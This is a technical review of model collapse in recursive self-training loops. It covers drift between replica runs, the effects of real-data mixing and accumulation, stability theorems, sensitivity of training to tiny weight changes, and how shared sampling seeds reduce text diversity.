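With shared draws, both runs use the same random number between 0 and 1 for each sentence, and each writes "while" if the number is below its own p. The second run then writes "while" whenever the first does, so its p never drops below the first run's. The runs end at opposite extremes in only 1% of cases, which is the difference between their chances of reaching 1. In the other 99%, the gap closes.

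Chance can therefore decide the outcome of a run even though the loop doesn't magnify small differences. Averaged over many pairs, the gap between these twins stays at 0.01 in every round. In the linear gap model, this case has a multiplier of 1 and fresh noise every round, so it excludes runs that replay the same draws, as one of Liu and Han's did.

Independent runs drift apart more slowly when each round uses more samples. After ten rounds starting from 0.50, they have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points with 100 samples per round and about 1.6 points with 10,000.

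Real text has many words, most of them rare. Suresh and colleagues show that a word which occurred c times in the original sample survives k rounds with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−c·g(k)), where g(1) = 1 and g(k+1) = 1 − exp(−g(k)).

For rare words in a large sample, this is close to the exact value. After ten rounds g is about 0.17, so a word that occurred once has a 16% chance of surviving, one that occurred four times has a 50% chance, and one that occurred ten times has an 82% chance. Two independent runs will therefore disagree most about words that occurred around four times, with an even chance that one run has kept such a word and the other has lost it. Both runs keep common words and usually lose the rarest ones.

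### When training adds a push of its own

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, points out that this loop is identical to the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model in population genetics of how chance alone changes a finite population. Trained networks copy less faithfully than resampling does. When Gilestro ran small networks through the same loop, two sequence generators gave some probability to items that had never appeared in their training data, and lost diversity more slowly than expected from resampling. An image model concentrated on its most common outputs and lost diversity faster.

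Smoothing bias should narrow the gap between two runs, because it pulls both towards whatever the network favours by default. Sharpening bias pushes p away from the middle, so it can push two runs near the middle in opposite directions.

A low sampling temperature is one source of sharpening. At temperature 0.8, the software raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1.25. Without sampling noise, a run that gives one of the tokens a probability of exactly 0.50 stays there, but a run that starts at 0.51 moves to 0.5125 after one round, 0.59 after ten and 0.97 after twenty. The loop therefore has a tipping point at 0.50, and near it the growth exponent is ln(1.25), or about 0.22 per round.

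Briesch and colleagues generated their logical expressions at temperature 0.8. They ran each of their main experiments only once, but they also ran a smaller set of experiments with five runs per starting condition. In every round, they trained a new model from scratch on 10,000 expressions from the previous round. In one condition, half of the initial expressions were true and half were false. Over ten rounds, one run moved quickly to only true expressions, another quickly to only false ones, a third drifted slowly towards true, and two stayed balanced.

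Resampling 10,000 expressions would spread the runs by only a couple of percentage points, so sampling chance alone can't explain how far apart they ended up. The other starting conditions also suggest that something besides chance shifts the mixture. When all the initial expressions were true, the share of true ones fell by about 20% in the first round and then climbed again. When all were false, the share of false ones followed the same pattern. Resampling alone would have left both shares near 80%. Retraining seems to pull runs toward either extreme, with a tipping point somewhere near the even mixture.

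The temperature is a plausible cause, but whether an expression is true depends on several tokens together, and each new network also started from different random weights. The five runs repeated the same setup but were not matched copies, so nobody can calculate a growth exponent from them. They are still some of the best evidence that a language-model loop can lead from nearly identical starts to opposite outcomes.

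### Runs that freeze in different places

With two spellings, a run can end in only two states. Suresh and colleagues also study a model that fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to n samples from its predecessor. In every run the standard deviation shrinks towards zero, while the mean settles at a different value each time. The mean settles because a narrower curve produces samples that lie closer together, and these move the next estimate of the mean less and less. Two such runs both lose all their variety but settle on different values, so measuring diversity alone would not tell them apart.

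Averages over many runs can be very misleading here. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* examines a version in which the mean is known and each round re-estimates only the variance σ². After T rounds the average squared error of the estimate is

((1 + 2/n)^T − 1)·σ⁴,

which grows without limit, although the chance that any given run has lost nearly all its variance approaches certainty. With n = 100 and 500 rounds, the average squared error is about 20,000 times σ⁴, while a typical run has kept less than 1% of its original variance. A few very rare runs with an enormous variance produce the huge average. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports cases of the same kind, and argues that what happens in almost every individual run is more informative than what happens on average.

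If the curve's spread stays fixed and each round re-estimates only the mean, the mean follows a random walk. A round with n(t) samples adds 1/n(t) to the mean's variance, in units of the curve's own variance. Twin runs that share their random draws stay exactly as far apart as they began. If the runs are independent and use n samples a round, their average squared distance grows by 2/n each round, in the same units.

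Increasing the sample size each round can stop the walk. If the number of samples doubles every round, the total variance never exceeds 2/n. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* proves more generally that the sample size must grow faster than linearly with the round number, and faster still if the estimates have a substantial bias. In the unbiased case, growth with the 1.5th power of the round number would be enough, which requires about 32 times the original sample by round ten. Larger samples keep new noise from accumulating but don't close a gap that already exists.

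### How real data close a gap

To close the gap between them, two runs need a shared input that doesn't depend on their current state, such as fresh human text. Suppose each round of the "while" loop adds m real sentences to the n generated ones, and twin runs receive the same real sentences. Only the generated part can differ, so each round multiplies the expected gap by n/(n + m). With 10 real sentences and 90 generated ones, the multiplier is 0.9, and about 35% of the gap remains after ten rounds. If the number of generated sentences rises to 990, the multiplier is 0.99, and about 90% remains.

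Chance still keeps independent runs apart. Gilestro found that as long as real samples are a small minority, each run settles at 2m/(2m + 1) of the diversity of the real data, whatever the value of n. One real sample a round preserves two thirds of the diversity, and ten preserve 95%. In the "while" loop, the diversity missing within each run equals the variance between runs. If the true share of "while" is 50%, ten real sentences a round lead to a long-run standard deviation of about 11 percentage points between runs, with either 90 or 990 generated sentences.

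The share of real data determines how quickly an old difference between runs fades, and the number of real samples determines how far apart chance keeps pushing the runs. If a developer adds more generated text but no more real text, chance pushes the runs just as far apart as before, but old differences take much longer to fade.

The average also hides what happens to rare items. An item with frequency p has only a 63% chance of appearing in a batch of 1/p real samples, so keeping a phrase that occurs once in 10,000 samples requires at least 10,000 real samples every round. Two runs could match closely on common text and still retain different rare facts.

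Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, reach a compatible result from the side of the error. They study a simplified language model that predicts the next token from counts. A share α of each round's data is real, and R₀ is the average squared error after the first training on real data alone. With the same number of samples n in each round, the error settles at

R₀ / (1 − (1 − 1/n)·(1 − α)²).

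For large n, the error is about 5.3 times R₀ with 10% real data and 1.3 times R₀ with 50%. Without real data, it rises to n times R₀. Two completely independent runs scatter around the same truth, so their average squared distance is twice the error of one run. If the real share stays constant and the training sets keep growing, both the error and the distance go to zero.

Experiments with trained networks roughly fit this pattern. Gilestro's image model went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen rounds when trained only on its own output, but it kept all thirty when about 10% of the data was real. Shumailov and colleagues likewise saw only minor degradation when they retained 10% of the original data. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) proves that any outside source of samples, however small, changes the type of behaviour in the very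 long run, though a small source may take many rounds to show its effect.

### The stability theorem

Neural networks are far more complicated than a table of frequencies, so *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves a result for a broad class of models trained by maximising the probability of the data. In its continuing loop, each round trains on a fixed set of real examples plus λ generated examples for every real one.

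Let θ* be the weights that fit unlimited real data best. The theorem requires

λ·(1 + Lε/c) < 1/2.

Here ε is the distance between the real data and what the model with weights θ* generates, again measured by how far probability has to move. It is zero if the model can match the data perfectly. The constant c, which Bertrand and colleagues write as α, measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from θ*, in the direction where it worsens least. The constant L limits how much this curvature can change between slightly different examples.

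The theorem assumes that such an L exists near θ* and that c is greater than zero. It also assumes that samples are unlimited and that training always finds the nearest best fit.

Let r stand for the left-hand side of the condition. Near θ*, one round multiplies any small distance from θ* by at most about r/(1 − r). The exact statement concerns the Jacobian, the matrix of how strongly each new weight responds to a small change in each old one. Its norm, the most by which it can stretch any small difference, is at most r/(1 − r), and that is below 1 exactly when r is below 1/2. (The paper's conclusion prints the condition with 1 in place of 1/2, but the bound needs 1/2.)

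If the model can match the data perfectly, r equals λ, and the condition requires more than two real examples for every generated one. With four real examples per generated one, the multiplier is at most 1/3, so the growth exponent is −1.1 or lower. Two runs that start close enough to θ* both approach it, and therefore each other.

The condition is stricter than necessary, at least in simple cases. For the mean of a bell curve with a fixed spread, the new estimate is (real mean + λ × old estimate)/(1 + λ). The multiplier on the old estimate is λ/(1 + λ), which is below 1 for any amount of generated data. Bertrand and colleagues leave open whether anything like their condition is necessary in general. In their experiments, one diffusion model stayed stable on small photographs of objects even with equal amounts of real and generated images. On photographs of faces, the same kind of model was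 stable only with less than about one generated image for every two real ones. Every model trained only on its own images got worse.

A second theorem covers limited samples. With high probability, each run stays within a certain distance of θ*, and that distance shrinks as the training sets grow and the optimisation becomes more exact. Two runs are then at most twice that distance apart. This doesn't quite prove that twins with shared draws converge, because the theorem limits how much sampling can shift the result of a round, but not how much it can change the round's response to a small difference.

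### Far from the good solution

The guarantee holds only within some distance of θ*, which the theorem doesn't specify. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) makes the same criticism. Further away, the loop may have other resting states, and a boundary between them would be a tipping point. Twins on opposite sides of it would end up far apart, even if the loop is stable around each resting state. A model trained well on real data probably starts near the good solution, but a poorly fitted one may not.

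The assumption that c is greater than zero also usually fails for large networks, because their weights can change in many directions without affecting the output, and c is zero in those directions. The outputs are therefore more likely to converge than the weights.

Bertrand and colleagues also don't filter the generated data. Filtering changes what the next model learns, and it can move the resting state or create new ones.

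With perfect learning, the diffusion loop of Khelifa and colleagues has no such boundary, because every start leads to the same final distribution. This distribution is a mixture of blurred copies of the real data, in which copies that have been through more rounds are blurrier and have less weight. As the share of real data approaches zero, the limit approaches pure noise. Runs can therefore agree because they have all lost the same detail, so agreement between them doesn't prove that their output is good. In an eight-round test on small photographs, with real data making up 10% to 90% of the training data, loops with more real data approached their limits faster, but all the loops settled at a similar distance from their limits.

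Their analysis also shows that a constant error repeated each round in any one component of the distribution adds up to at most 1/α times its size, where α is the share of training data that is real. With 10% real data, the total is at most ten times the error from a single round.

*A Theoretical Perspective* finds the same ceiling in a different setting. Its bound on the total shift of the data after i rounds contains the factor (1 − (1 − α)^i)/α, where α is the share of real data. With 10% real data, this factor is 6.5 after ten rounds and never exceeds 10, but without real data it equals i and keeps growing. The paper's recursive stability measures the difference caused by altering one example in the original data. Because the original data return in every round, the altered example does too. For transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the paper proves that this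 difference is at most of order 1/n with n examples and a constant real share. However, the proof covers models that learn from examples in their prompt, not repeated updates of the weights.

### Replacing data and accumulating data

When fresh real data aren't available every round, keeping the old data is an easier alternative. Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain why this helps by using a sequence of linear regressions, each of which fits the outputs of the one before. The error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new data replace old data, but stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulate.

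The random walk of a mean shows how this works. When a loop accumulates, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the pool, so its sampling error moves the estimate by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much variance. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a loop that trains on the newest model's output alone but generates as much of it as the accumulated pool would contain. There the variance adds up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit. In units of the sampling variance of one ordinary batch, the totals are:

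| What each round trains on | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The newest batch, always the same size | 10 | 100 |
| The newest batch, as large as the accumulated pool | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All batches so far, including the real data | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Accumulating therefore stops runs from drifting apart, but in this example it doesn't pull them back together. Suppose the tenth batch in one twin's pool has a mean that is off by 1. That twin's estimate shifts by 0.1. The odd batch's share of the pool then shrinks, but every later batch comes from a model that is already off by 0.1, so the gap stays at 0.1. Under replacement it would have stayed at 1. A difference in the first batch isn't reduced at all, because the pool has no earlier data to dilute it.

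Unlike accumulation, training on a fixed share of real data erases old differences, but each round still adds new noise if the training sets stay the same size. Bakshi and Chakraborty find that accumulation alone can't improve a model over repeated rounds, while a fixed share of real data combined with growing training sets can.

The experiments mostly support the theory. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared replacement and accumulation for bell curves, a more flexible method of estimating distributions, and fine-tuned language models. Replacement led to collapse in all three settings. Accumulation kept the error on held-out data from diverging, even though the share of real data went to zero. They also tried a compromise that accumulates all the data but trains each model on a subset of constant size, as a developer with a fixed computing budget might,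 and found that performance declined slowly.

When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, the error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. In Briesch and colleagues' growing pool, diversity fell by about 36% over 50 rounds when at most 1% of each new batch was real, and by about 11% when 25% was real.

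The proofs have gaps too. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), by Barzilai and Shamir, gives guarantees for a general class of models trained on accumulating data. But for a fixed sample size, those guarantees cover only a limited number of rounds, as *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* points out. This limit may not matter much for experiments with five or ten rounds.

### Loops that train on each other's output

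The analysis so far treats two runs as separate, but they influence each other if both publish their text on the web and later models train on it. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) extend the stability theorem to a network of such models in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*.

They give each model i an amplification factor β(i), a limit on how strongly its training magnifies a small change in the generated data it receives. For a one-parameter model that can match the real data exactly and trains on its own output, the factor is λ/(1 + λ), the same as in the bell-curve example. They then multiply β(i) by the share of model i's generated data that comes from model j, and collect these products in a matrix D. Small disturbances fade if the spectral radius of D, the long-run growth factor per multiplication by D, is below 1. As with a single model, this holds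 only near a resting state.

A network can be stable even if one of its members is unstable. If two models train only on each other's output and have factors of 0.5 and 1.5, a disturbance shrinks by a quarter each time it goes round the loop, so the spectral radius is about 0.87 per round. With factors of 0.8 and 1.5, the spectral radius would be about 1.1, and the theorem would no longer guarantee stability.

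Exchange also makes the models more alike. For a symmetric network in which each model reproduces its training mixture accurately, Wei and colleagues show that the variance between the models' outputs is at most

(variance between their real datasets) / (1 + λμ)²,

where μ measures how well connected the network is. If two models each take half of their generated data from the other, μ is 1. With equal amounts of real and generated data, the distance between the models is then at most half the distance between their real datasets. If they exchange nothing, μ is zero and the bound promises no reduction.

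Wei and colleagues tested four image models that had different real data. More generated data and denser exchange both made the models more alike. Without any exchange, however, the differences did not shrink as the share of generated data rose, which they attribute to instability in the individual models. They ran each of these configurations only once, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

*A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) studies what happens when one model writes a large share of a common pool. As its title indicates, the dominant model slowed the drift more than it changed its direction. Either way, a common pool complicates comparisons between replica runs. Replicas that train on each other's text are no longer independent, so the spread among them will probably understate how differently the same recipe could have turned out.

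## How one round of training magnifies a small difference in weights

Every round of a self-training loop includes a training run that takes hundreds or thousands of steps and stops at one of many good solutions. A tiny difference at the start can determine which one. Most theory about repeated retraining instead assumes that each round finds the best fit to its data, or comes close.

### Copy, perturb and compare

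In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how training affects a small difference in weights, mostly in networks that classify small photographs. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. Then they trained both copies to the end on the same examples in the same order, with arithmetic that gives the same result every time. Without the change, the two copies stayed identical, so any final difference came from the change alone.

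The size of each change is relative to the size of the network's initial weights, so 0.01 means about 1%. Some changes pointed in a random direction. Others followed the gradient of one randomly chosen batch of examples, which is like taking one extra training step. The second kind more closely resembles what happens in a self-training loop when one twin's training set contains a few extra examples.

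Two networks with different weights may still be variants of the same solution. The loss barrier tests for this. The loss L is the error that training reduces, and θ and θ′ are the two networks' weights. The barrier is the largest value of

L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

for any α between 0 and 1. In other words, the researchers blend the two sets of weights in varying proportions and look for the blend whose loss rises furthest above the weighted average of the two networks' own losses. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and an equal blend has a loss of 1.1, the barrier is at least 1. Without a barrier, the two networks probably lie in the same valley of the loss, and a developer can average their weights without losing quality. With a high barrier, training has led them into different valleys.

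In ResNet-20, a small image network, changing a single weight at the start of training by an amount well below the rounding noise of ordinary hardware was enough to produce a barrier. When Kwok and colleagues made the same changes 0.5% of the way through training, around step 125 of 25,000, the barriers were much lower. Halfway through, only changes about a tenth as large as the initial weights still produced a barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower increase in the learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each step) both reduced the early sensitivity, but even together they didn't remove it.

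The barriers probably reflect real differences between the networks. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible did not lower the barriers. A better matching method might lower them, but the networks with high barriers also tended to represent the same images differently in their last layers.

### Fine-tuning is more stable, with exceptions

Most self-training loops fine-tune an existing model, so they should start well past the most sensitive period. When Kwok and colleagues pretrained a larger image network on one set of photographs and fine-tuned it on another, changes of up to 1% at the start of fine-tuning produced almost no barrier.

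However, the two copies did not move back together. In one comparison, a change of 0.001% led to a final distance of 39.4 between the weights, and a change of 1% led to 40.4. A thousandfold larger initial change increased the final distance by less than 3%, so both differences had grown to about the same limit. Fine-tuning was stable only in that both copies stayed in the same valley. Networks in the same valley can still give different answers to individual questions, and in a self-training loop those answers become training data.

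Language models were less predictable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and two million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the most heavily pretrained version had the highest barriers. A version of OLMo with a billion weights showed the same tendency when fine-tuned on mathematical word problems. They suspect that very long pretraining fits a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle. They averaged only two runs per setting, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

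The choice of measure also matters more for language models. In the image networks, copies whose weights were farther apart usually had higher barriers between them. In the fine-tuned BERT models, weight distance and barrier height were almost unrelated on some tasks.

### Sensitive and stable moments in pretraining

Sensitivity doesn't simply fade after the first few steps. Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps on web text. At ten points along the way, they changed the weights by about one part in 100,000 and continued training both versions on the same batches. The outcome depended heavily on when they made the change:

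| Measure | Change at step 2,000 | Change at step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative difference between the updates, 200 steps later | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Top choices that differ, 1,000 steps later | about 27% | 1–1.5% |
| Identical greedy answers, 1,000 steps later | 0% | 75% |
| Identical answers on multiple-choice tests, 1,000 steps later | 87% | 99% |

A relative difference of 0.96 means that the difference between the two updates is almost as large as one of the updates. The change at step 2,000 altered 35.7% of the model's top choices and 16.2% of its multiple-choice answers after only 200 more steps. Fewer than 1% of its greedy answers stayed the same. Yet the average loss on held-out text differed by at most 0.06 between the versions, so a developer who watched only the loss would have thought the runs were nearly equivalent.

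Small changes to the Adam optimizer's running averages affect training about as much as small changes to the weights. To calculate each update, Adam divides a running average of past gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. A small difference in the weights changes the gradients, which change both averages and the next update. Where the average of the squares is small, the division can turn a tiny difference in gradients into a much larger one in the update. When Liu and colleagues changed only one of the averages by one part in 100,000, the updates 200 steps later differed by an average of 0.51 or 0.53 across the ten checkpoints, depending on which average they changed, compared with 0.51 when they changed the weights.

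They also devised a score that estimates sensitivity without training a second copy. It starts with a tiny random difference in the weights and calculates how one Adam step would change it. The size of the result combines the relative difference in the weights, the relative difference in the next update, and the change in Adam's scaling of each weight. The program then shrinks the difference back to a standard size and repeats the calculation. With K repetitions, the score is

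S = ln(last growth factor)/K.

The score uses only the last repetition's factor, so it isn't a growth exponent, even though it includes a logarithm. If three repetitions multiplied the difference by 2, 5 and 20, the growth exponent would be ln(200)/3, or about 1.8, but the score would be ln(20)/3, or about 1.0. Liu and colleagues use the score only to rank checkpoints. It was highest at step 2,000 (1.12) and lowest at step 4,000 (0.16).

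The learning rate may explain much of this contrast. It rose for 1,000 steps and then fell, so at step 2,000 it was about 3.7 times as high as at step 4,000. Across the ten checkpoints, the final difference between updates had a correlation of 0.98 with the learning rate and 0.64 with the score.

The contrast recurred with other training seeds, but its timing and size varied. The most sensitive checkpoints came at steps 2,000, 1,500 and 3,500, and the updates that followed differed by 0.96, 0.96 and 0.24. At the stable checkpoints, the updates differed by between 0.02 and 0.04. A developer therefore can't assume that a step that was safe in one run will be safe in the next.

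A round of fine-tuning probably resembles the test on OLMo more than the test on the small model. In the OLMo test, Liu and colleagues continued training an existing model with 1.5 billion weights, at a peak learning rate one-fortieth of the small model's. About a third of greedy answers differed after 200 steps, nearly as many as after 1,000. The versions seem to have separated early and then leveled off, with far less difference between them than in the small model.

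Liu and colleagues made the small model less sensitive by lowering the learning rate, damping Adam's averages and capping the size of updates during the most sensitive parts of training. The same change at step 2,000 then altered only 0.83% of top choices instead of 35.7%, and 88.3% of greedy answers stayed identical. But the final loss rose from 3.92 to 4.03, and perplexity from about 50 to 56. A stronger version reduced the separation further and raised perplexity to about 63. When they chose the moments by gradient size instead of the score, the change altered 0.76% of top choices at a similar loss, so the damping itself seems to matter more than its exact timing.

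### Does the difference grow exponentially?

The simplest form of training, gradient descent, subtracts the gradient times the learning rate η from the weights. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, one step multiplies a small difference between two runs by

1 − ηh.

The difference shrinks if ηh, the learning rate times the curvature, is between 0 and 2. It grows if the curvature is negative, as at the top of a hill, or greater than 2/η, in which case each step overshoots the bottom of the valley and lands farther from it than it started.

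*Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2025) illustrates how a training step changes a small difference in weights, using a model with one weight w and the loss w⁴/4 − w²/2. The loss has a hilltop at 0 and valleys at −1 and 1. At learning rate η, one step multiplies a small difference by 1 + η − 3ηw². When η is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.1 at the hilltop and 0.8 at the bottom of each valley. Two runs that start close together near the hilltop therefore separate at first, then come back together if they started on the same side or settle in different valleys if they didn't. Once the learning rate exceeds 1, a step magnifies small differences even at the bottom of a valley, and at higher rates the weight moves chaotically.

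Jiménez-González and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and repeated the training with each of its roughly 50,000 starting weights changed by at most 0.00000001. Every step used the whole training set, so chance played no part after the start. At a learning rate of 10, the distance between the runs grew exponentially for about 30 steps. The average growth exponent was 0.68 per step, so the distance nearly doubled each time. They found no exponential growth at low learning rates. Training was fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5, close to the rate at which nearly every starting network showed exponential growth.

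Danovski and colleagues had found the same pattern in their 83-weight network for classifying irises. At a learning rate of 0.01, the distance rose and fell irregularly, with a slow upward drift. At a learning rate of 1, it grew exponentially, at an average rate of about 0.33 per step. That average leaves out the roughly 10% of starting networks without a clear exponential phase, so it somewhat overstates typical growth.

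In a follow-up study, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) showed that one number can be enough to detect this kind of growth. They described the digit network at each step by its distances to the same network at every other step, and compressed those distances into a single value. This value showed the same exponential phase, which ended after about 20 to 30 steps. They also compared the final values from 26 nearly identical starts, which stayed close together at learning rates below about 7.5 and spread out widely at higher rates.

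Kwok and colleagues, however, found no exponential growth in ResNet-20, either in the distance between weights or in the loss barrier. They trained the network under quite different conditions, with batches of 128 images and a learning rate that rose gradually at the start. The multiplier changes as the learning rate and the batch change from step to step, so the distance need not grow at a steady exponential rate even if every step magnifies it.

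The exponential phase may also have been too short to see. A phase of 30 steps would take up only about 0.1% of Kwok and colleagues' training run. They report that the curves for initial changes of different sizes were almost indistinguishable, so the copies had probably reached a common ceiling by the time they were compared. The slower growth they saw afterwards could come from the ceiling rising as the networks move further from their starting point.

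In another OLMo experiment, Liu and colleagues used a different optimizer, Muon, for most of the weights and measured growth over just three steps. A change of one part in a million grew to between 0.024 and 0.072, a factor of roughly 29 to 42 per step. Some of this growth arises because the measure combines differences in the weights with differences in the next update, and only the weights differed at the start. Low-precision arithmetic may also contribute, since even a tiny change can make a number round to the next value that the computer can store. After 200 steps the updates still differed by less than 10%, so the initial rate can't have lasted long.

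The studies may therefore conflict less than they seem to. Measuring the distance after each of the first hundred steps, for initial changes of several sizes, would show whether ResNet-20 has a brief exponential phase. For a self-training loop, the ceiling probably matters more than the growth rate, because a round of training usually has hundreds of steps and a difference that doubles at each step reaches the ceiling long before the round ends.

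### Boundaries with structure at every scale

With exponential growth, a smaller initial difference delays the separation. At a growth rate of 0.68 per step, making the difference ten times smaller delays it by ln(10)/0.68, or about 3.4 steps. But Ly and Gong (2025) argue in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* that greater precision may do almost nothing to make the final outcome more predictable.

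A basin is the set of starting weights that lead to the same outcome. In an ordinary basin, a small change to the starting weights can alter the outcome only near the boundary. In a riddled basin, every point has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different outcome, so even a tiny change can alter the outcome from any starting point.

Ly and Gong show how this can arise in a network with two neurons and four weights. If the neurons start out identical, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. The networks with identical neurons therefore form a surface that training can't leave. At a high learning rate, training moves chaotically along this surface. The surface attracts nearby networks on average but repels them at certain points, and a repelled network can end up somewhere else. The chaotic motion repeatedly passes close to these points, so the starting weights that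 lead to escape are mixed at every scale with those that don't.

To measure the effect, they start pairs of networks a distance ε apart and record the share f(ε) whose outcomes differ. For small distances this share follows

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ,

where φ is the uncertainty exponent. With a smooth boundary φ is 1, so halving the distance halves the share. In the four-weight network φ was 0.08, so halving the share required a distance about 5,800 times smaller.

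They also tested VGG-12, a deeper image network, on handwritten digits with half the labels scrambled. There φ was zero to within 0.002 as the size of the initial difference varied over ten orders of magnitude. In 48% of cases, changing one weight by the smallest amount the computer can store altered which neurons in the last hidden layer faded to nothing. The effect on behaviour was much smaller. The two trained networks disagreed on about 2.9% of images, however small the initial difference.

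Exponential growth could also explain the flat result for VGG-12. At a rate of 0.68 per step, a difference grows by ten orders of magnitude in about 34 steps, so even the smallest change would have time to reach the ceiling. Ly and Gong verified the conditions for riddling in the four-weight network, but they say only that the results for larger networks are consistent with it. In practice, riddling and exponential growth have much the same consequence, because a computer can't represent the tiny differences needed to distinguish them.

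Lower learning rates made outcomes reproducible, but they also made the networks perform worse in most set-ups. This agrees with the drawback of stabilising the small language model, and with the digit network, which learned fastest near the onset of exponential growth. Developers may therefore have to accept some sensitivity to train efficiently.

### What the next round inherits

In a restarting loop, the difference between twins reaches the next round only if their selected texts differ. They probably would, if the OLMo results are a guide. A third of greedy answers differed in the OLMo test, and at that rate about 700 of the 2,100 passages in Liu and Han's loop would differ between the twins after one round. The number would probably be higher, because the passages are longer than the 64-token answers in the OLMo test.

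The twins would then train on partly different text throughout the second round, which has a larger effect than a single change to the weights. In the experiment with Muon, Liu and colleagues gave one copy of the model a different stream of training text from step 1,000 onward. After 200 steps, the copies' top choices differed in 8.7% of positions, compared with at most 1.9% after any one-off change to the weights or the optimizer's memory. A restarting loop could therefore make twins about as different as replicas within two or three rounds. This extrapolates from pretraining experiments and would need testing in an actual loop.

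Models that write different passages may still behave alike. In the OLMo test, the KL divergence between the models was below 0.001, so each model would have given the other's text almost as high a probability as its own. Training may mostly give the twins new, independent random draws. Whether a trait or the diversity of the text then develops differently depends on how the whole loop responds to those draws. A loop can turn twins into replicas within a few rounds and still lead all its replicas to similar behaviour.

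In a continuing loop, the difference in weights also carries over, and later rounds may be more sensitive to it than the first. Restarting the learning-rate schedule each round brings back the high rates at which small differences grew most in the 77-million-weight model. Additional training may also make a model more brittle, as long pretraining did in some of the BERT and OLMo experiments. Resetting the optimizer's memory between rounds would not remove the difference, because the twins' weights would still produce different gradients, and Adam would build different averages from them.

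## The random seed used to sample training text

The random numbers used to sample a loop's training text can matter as much as the training itself. Liu and Han did two runs that differed in one line of code, and only the run that reused its seed in every round lost its diversity.

### How one seed gives every prompt the same draws

Liu and Han generate text with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. To pick a token, vLLM draws a random number for each token in the vocabulary from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. It then divides each token's probability by its random number and picks the token with the largest ratio. If "of" has a probability of 40% and its random number is 1.6, its ratio is 0.25. If "in" has a probability of 10% and its random number is 0.2, its ratio is 0.5, so "in" ranks above "of".

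For a single prompt, this method is exact, because it picks each token with the probability that the model gives it. Problems arise when many prompts share a seed. vLLM gives each seeded prompt its own random number generator, so that its draws don't depend on the other prompts in the batch. Generators with the same seed start in the same state and produce the same numbers, which then favor the same tokens at the same positions in thousands of unrelated texts.

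Suppose a token has probability p and draws the number x. Averaged over the draws of its competitors, its chance of winning is

w(p) = exp(−x·(1 − p)/p).

With p = 5% and a draw of 0.01, which is about the lowest 1% of draws, w is 83%. The token then appears at that position in about 83% of the texts if the prompts share draws, compared with about 5% if each prompt has its own. In one test, the word "in" had an extremely low draw at the fourteenth position, and StableLM-2-1.6B wrote it there in 262 of 800 texts, when about 5 were expected. Two other models that number their tokens the same way wrote "in" at that position in 281 and 268 texts.

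Sharing a random seed across prompts can make texts from different prompts begin with the same words. This can be detected only by comparing texts across prompts, because each text is a correct sample on its own. Before any self-training, between 6% and 9% of texts from five models began with the same three words as another text when the prompts shared a seed, compared with at most 0.3% when each prompt had its own seed.

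### Four ways to set the seed

Liu and Han varied whether the whole batch shared a seed and whether the seed was reused every round. They tested all four combinations on StableLM-2-1.6B and the larger StableLM-3B. The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were unique after three rounds of training, with the smaller model first.

| | Same draws return every round | New draws every round |
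|---|---|---|
| All prompts share the draws | 0.152 and 0.051 | 0.955 and 0.981 |
| Each prompt has its own draws | 0.998 and 0.999 | 0.999 and 1.000 |

Variety started at 0.98 or higher in all the runs. Using the same random draws for every prompt didn't reduce it much alone, and neither did reusing draws from round to round, but the two together removed nearly all of it. Fine-tuning makes the tokens selected by the draws more probable. If the next round uses the same draws, those tokens are selected again, in more texts, and the following round of training raises their probability further. New draws mostly favour other tokens. If each prompt has its own draws, no token has an advantage across the whole batch, so training has no common phrase to reinforce.

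Liu and Han compared a replayed shared seed with independent seeds in eight models. Seven of them, from five model families, ended with variety between 0.045 and 0.38 with the replayed seed and at 0.98 or above with independent seeds. The eighth, SmolLM2-1.7B, barely lost any variety in either case. The training seed was the same in every round of every run, so repeating it doesn't cause the collapse.

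The quality filter did not reduce the repetition. It evaluates each text separately, so a phrase that occurs once in every text passes easily.

The two StableLM-2-1.6B runs with shared seeds both use seed 42 for the first batch, so they train on nearly the same text in the first round and receive different samples only afterwards. The gap between their diversity scores was 0.07 after one round of training, 0.52 after two and 0.80 after three. Because the replayed seed perturbs training repeatedly, the increase from 0.07 to 0.52 doesn't give a growth exponent for a difference introduced once.

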